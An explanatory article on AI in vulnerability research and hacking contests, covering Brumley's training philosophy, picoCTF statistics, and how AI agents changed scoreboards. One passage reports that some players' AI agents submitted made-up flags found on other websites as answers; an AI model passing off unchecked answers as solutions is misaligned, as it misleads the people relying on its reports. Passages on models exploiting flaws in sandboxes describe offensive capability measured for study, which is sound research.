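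Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, makes nearly the same argument in the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). She says AI is less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. She adds that adding models doesn't bring the variety that adding people does, because the models learn from similar data. In HackerOne's survey of researchers, 72 per cent said business-logic flaws were their fastest-growing category. But she would not predict how long people will keep the advantage.

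HackerOne, like Bugcrowd, sells access to human hackers, so both companies have a reason to say customers still need those hackers. Sprague's survey shows where hackers are putting their effort, which may be where they can still earn money, but it doesn't show that AI would fail there.

Daniel Stenberg, who has no commercial interest in hackers, maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. He has to deal with the reports that hackers and their AI tools send him. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) called AI great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". The reports are now mostly accurate about the bug but often wrong about whether it is a vulnerability. Deciding that takes a person hours or days per report, while the repair is usually quick. His experience supports Brumley's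 view that people are needed for judgement, but not the idea that they are needed to find the bugs.

Others in the field also disagree about AI's role in finding vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty programmes, says companies that dismissed security staff in favour of AI are hiring again. According to TechFinitive's *Don’t panic, says Katie Moussouris*, she thinks people are cheaper and more effective than AI at finding vulnerabilities and judging their severity. By contrast, Carlini, who works for a company that sells language models, calls them the most significant development in security since the internet and sees no sign of progress slowing.

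A proper test would give people, AI and mixed teams the same unfamiliar programs and the same amount of time. The existing evidence is weaker. At DEF CON in 2016, one team combined its players with its machine from the Cyber Grand Challenge and came tenth, where LegitBS lists Shellphish. Rebert pointed out that nobody can tell from such a result whether the people or the machine deserves the credit.

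Lee and Brumley tested a crude form of supervision, in which a program reminded the model to submit its work or to keep going. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8, down from 16. Mythos Preview fully exploited 16 flaws with reminders and 18 without. An expert could give better advice than a fixed reminder, but the results show that intervening can make a model perform worse as well as better.

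Mixed teams have still become normal. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of researchers' submissions involving AI rose from 16 per cent in the first week the company tracked it to about 66 per cent by spring 2026. The researchers reported their own use of AI, but Wordfence pays the same with or without it, so they had little reason to lie. The total number of submissions has risen by 453 per cent since October 2025. The figures show that hackers find AI worth using, but they don't distinguish Otto's kind of partnership, in which the model did most of the thinking, from the kind Brumley describes.

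## Why does he train people through hacking competitions?

Brumley wants more people to think like attackers, and he believes they learn to do so by attacking things. He hoped automation would ease the shortage of skilled hackers, but he was already training people. His students formed a contest team about three years before he co-founded ForAllSecure.

### Learning to attack first

Brumley told *Decipher* in 2020 that university lecturers often teach the history of security problems and, when they get to software, tell students "don't make a mistake programming". He thinks this teaches very little. A programmer may have heard of buffer overflows without understanding how the code on the screen could contain one, and few look for them because employers pay programmers for features. He starts his own courses with attack, according to Security Boulevard, and students learn to find a new vulnerability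 and write an original exploit for it.

He gave an example to Cloudflare TV (2021) in February 2021. A student can read how RSA encryption works and feel that they understand it, but in a contest they have to work out what happens if the programmer picks a bad prime number or a low exponent. RSA turns a message into a number *m*, raises it to a public power *e*, and keeps the remainder after division by a public number *n*. If *n* is 2,773 and *e* is 3, the message 12 becomes 12³, or 1,728. Because 1,728 is smaller than *n*, the remainder is also 1,728, and anyone can recover the message by taking the cube root. Real values of *n* have hundreds of digits, but the cube of a short message can still be smaller. Programmers prevent this by padding the message with random data, and a student can learn why padding is needed by breaking a message without it.

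People ask Brumley whether he worries about his students becoming criminals. He answers that they are "confusing an expert in computer security with a criminal", and that nobody bans chemistry for fear of another *Breaking Bad*, the television series about a chemistry teacher who makes methamphetamine. The comparison is a little weak, because his students write working exploits, whereas chemistry students aren't taught to make methamphetamine. He also mentions a student who found a flaw in a Tesla, and graduates who went to the National Security Agency, but these examples don't show that nobody misuses the training. The better defence is that people who protect software need the same skills, and that criminals can learn them elsewhere.

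### From puzzle to flag

Players call the puzzle-board format "Jeopardy-style", after the television quiz. picoCTF's board usually has six categories, including cryptography, forensics and attacks on websites. The answer to each puzzle is a flag, a piece of hidden text. Megan Kearns, who manages the contest, explains in ForAllSecure's *Learn Competitive Hacking with picoCTF* that players know to look for the contest's name followed by something in curly braces.

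Suppose a beginner's puzzle is the text cvpbPGS{fuvsg_onpx}, which has the format of a flag but the wrong letters. The Caesar cipher, one of the oldest ciphers, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. If the first word is really picoCTF, then *c* stands for *p*, which is 13 places later. The second letter fits too, because counting 13 places from *v*, and going back to *a* after *z*, gives *i*. Moving all the letters 13 places gives picoCTF{shift_back}. The player enters that on the site, which immediately marks it correct.

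The organisers want players to look up what they don't know, such as the Caesar cipher. Brumley remembers that the first puzzle in the school contest showed an error code whose meaning was the top result in a web search. The puzzle was meant to give students permission to search.

*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) explains that teams in an attack-and-defence contest score in short rounds, based on how many flags they steal from rivals and whether their own programs still work. Brumley advises beginners to stay away from these contests because they will "just get creamed". Experienced teams try a new exploit on the weakest opponent first, because an exploit that fails there won't work on a strong team, and a strong team might copy an exploit used against it.

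### The Plaid Parliament of Pwning and picoCTF

The Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) began around 2009, when one of Brumley's students wanted to enter contests and they formed a team at Carnegie Mellon. It won DEF CON's contest in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2017 and 2019. It then won every year from 2022 to 2025 as part of a merged team with players from the University of British Columbia and the security firm Theori, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*. No team has won more often. In August 2026 the merged group designed the contest instead, and Blue Water won, Georgia Tech reports.

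In ForAllSecure's *Inside DEF CON'S Champion CTF Team PPP* (2020), a player who goes by Zaratec says PPP took only 20 to 25 people to Las Vegas because people in a larger group duplicate each other's work. Some rival teams had about a hundred. Most of PPP's players worked in a hotel suite, away from the noise of the contest hall.

Brumley and PPP's students created picoCTF in 2013 to give teenagers the introduction to hacking they wished they had had. The contest is free and runs in a web browser. Carnegie Mellon is renaming it CyLab Security Academy. The table combines recent figures from *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) with the numbers Kearns gave on the podcast.

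| Year | Took part in the annual contest | Registered users |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 6,000 | – |
| 2019 | 39,349 | – |
| Late 2020 | – | 115,879 |
| 2021 | – | over 105,000 |
| 2026 | 14,286 | over 1 million |

The apparent fall in users in 2021 is probably due to a move to a new site. The number has since grown about tenfold, yet the 2026 contest drew far fewer people than the 2019 one. Until 2018, the organisers closed the site after each contest. When they began leaving it open, many more people used the puzzles than had competed, including teachers who set up 2,227 classrooms. But a registered user may have visited only once. The site has recorded 10.7 million solved puzzles, or about ten per account. Although the contest began for school pupils, only 30 per cent of the people in the 2026 contest were at school.

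### What do players learn?

Players on *The Hacker Mind* say much of contest play carries over to their work. Eyre, the PPP member who remembered Mayhem beating her team to an exploit, tracks hacker groups for a living. She told ForAllSecure that contests taught her to keep staring at a problem, and that she uses the same programming and reverse engineering in her job. Zaratec says that when she reads about flaws that companies paid researchers for finding, they often remind her of contest puzzles. In ForAllSecure's *How To Become A 1337 Hacker*, John Hammond, who plays and designs contests, says employers like the drive that players show.

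Tim Becker says in the same episode that he learned most of his skills from contests. But he adds that in puzzles based on real software, the bug is usually "more or less obvious" and the work is in exploiting it. He therefore recommends contests for practising exploits but wouldn't call them the best way to learn bug hunting. This is awkward for Brumley, who wants students to learn how attackers find zero-days.

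Brumley told Cloudflare TV that when hiring, he would care more about an applicant's contest results than about a CISSP, a common security certificate. He looks up the ranking of the applicant's team on CTFtime, a site that lists contests. So a good record can help someone get a job whether or not the contests taught them anything.

These are also the people who stuck with the competitions. Zaratec's teacher first gave her school's contest entry to some older pupils, who soon lost interest. Evan Johnson, who interviewed Brumley for Cloudflare TV, once spent a whole day on a puzzle and then learned that he should have searched for a prime number in a certificate. Brumley admitted that experts used to run contests for other experts and expected newcomers to solve nothing in their first three. He thought most people would not get through that. PPP's titles don't prove that the training works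 either, because the team attracts students who are already good. Zaratec chose Carnegie Mellon after watching PPP crush everyone at a contest in New York.

The best available data come from picoCTF itself. Of the players who competed in 2021 and returned in 2022, 84 per cent improved their rank relative to the field, compared with 41 per cent of those whose second contest came after 2023, when AI tools were widely available. Kearns and colleagues suspect that some of the later players relied on AI and learned less.

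The first figure is encouraging, but people who enjoy hacking are more likely to come back, and there is no comparison with similar students who learned another way. The second may be a poor measure of learning. A player who beats 60 per cent of the field one year can improve a great deal and still beat only 50 per cent the next if everyone else has started using AI. The earlier group is also small, with 800 players compared with 3,824, and comes from only one pair of years.

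### What has AI done to the contests?

Ned, who worked on Mayhem and played for PPP, thought people could automate contests far more than they had. He told Vamosi that nobody had a reason to pay for it, since the players were students with a hobby. Language models removed that obstacle. In March 2025, Keane Lucas of Anthropic noticed that picoCTF had started and pasted the first puzzle into Claude, the company's chatbot, which solved it after he downloaded a tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). Anthropic reports that Claude went on to solve 32 of the 41 puzzles and came 297th of 10,460 teams, though almost 4,000 of those teams had solved nothing.

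A year later the top of the picoCTF scoreboard had stopped working as a measure of skill.

| picoCTF's hard puzzles and top teams | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | 81% | 100% |
| Points between first and fiftieth place | 1,500 | 0 |
| Median time until any team solved a hard puzzle | about 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Teams ranked 6 to 50 that finished everything within a day | 0% | 18% |

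The site doesn't record whether players use AI, so Kearns and colleagues had to infer the cause. They say the puzzles were no easier, and that leaked answers would have produced a later burst of solutions among weaker teams. The first point rests on the organisers' judgement of difficulty, but a tester's account of another contest supports the researchers' inference. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes that year's BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest in which 16 teams solved every puzzle. The top ten had automated the whole process with software that watched for new puzzles, set several AI agents to work on each and submitted the flags. The tester had come fifth in 2025 playing alone, and estimated that without AI they would have come about 75th in 2026.

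Some picoCTF players seem not to have watched what their agents were doing. The agents found made-up flags on other websites and submitted them as answers. Several players contacted the organisers to contest their disqualification or to ask for the sites to be removed. This evidence is preliminary and comes from a small share of players, but it supports Brumley's case for learning to attack, because someone who understood the puzzle could have checked the answer.

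AI has affected harder contests less. Include Security reported that language models gave major help with only two challenges at DEF CON in 2025. Experienced players told the company that AI performs worst where there is little training data. The 2026 DEF CON challenges included a programming language made of bird emoji and a custom computer architecture, both of which would have been new to any model.

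Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest used AI agents. Hack The Box's chief executive takes this to mean that AI accompanies strong players rather than replacing them. But the agents may be the reason some of those teams finished in the top 25.

Organisers disagree about how to respond to AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids all generative AI, even to complete a line of code, partly because beginners lose the will to learn when others get instant answers. UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) describes a separate division with the same puzzles as the regular one, for people who want the traditional contest. The student contest iCTF instead added challenges about AI agents, according to UCSB's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).

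Debono, whose security firm OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for new formats, says a puzzle-board ranking increasingly measures how much computing a team can buy. He also thinks AI breaks the way people used to learn, which was to fail at a puzzle and then read how someone else solved it.

People often suggest attack-and-defence contests because teams must respond to opponents as well as find flaws. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports on a contest in which a defending team of AI agents could not match the best students, though models have improved since then. Debono points out that such contests also require several players and reward teams that arrive with tools already built. Brumley tells beginners to avoid these contests.

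Many players are less troubled. *CTFs and AI* reports that 80 per cent of respondents to a feedback form from the 2026 Ph0wn contest held no grudge against AI, including 30 per cent who just wanted to win, with or without it. People who had already given up on contests would not have filled in the form.

Brumley's argument in his 2026 essay for Bugcrowd has consequences for hacking contests, though he doesn't mention them. He uses the mathematician Richard Hamming's test, that a problem is important only if it matters and someone has a plausible way to attack it. Time travel, for example, would matter enormously, but nobody knows where to start. Brumley thinks AI has made it possible to work on problems that used to need too much manual work, such as finding flaws on a large scale and drafting patches. He says it has also made other questions more urgent, including what evidence a machine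 should produce before anyone believes its report of a flaw.

Brumley now wants researchers to choose the questions and judge the evidence, but competition puzzles give little practice at either, because the organisers choose the questions and players check their answers by submitting a flag. He doesn't explain how students will gain that judgement if agents do the hands-on work for them. Kearns and colleagues are developing puzzles in which players must also explain their method and its limits, which is closer to the job Brumley describes.
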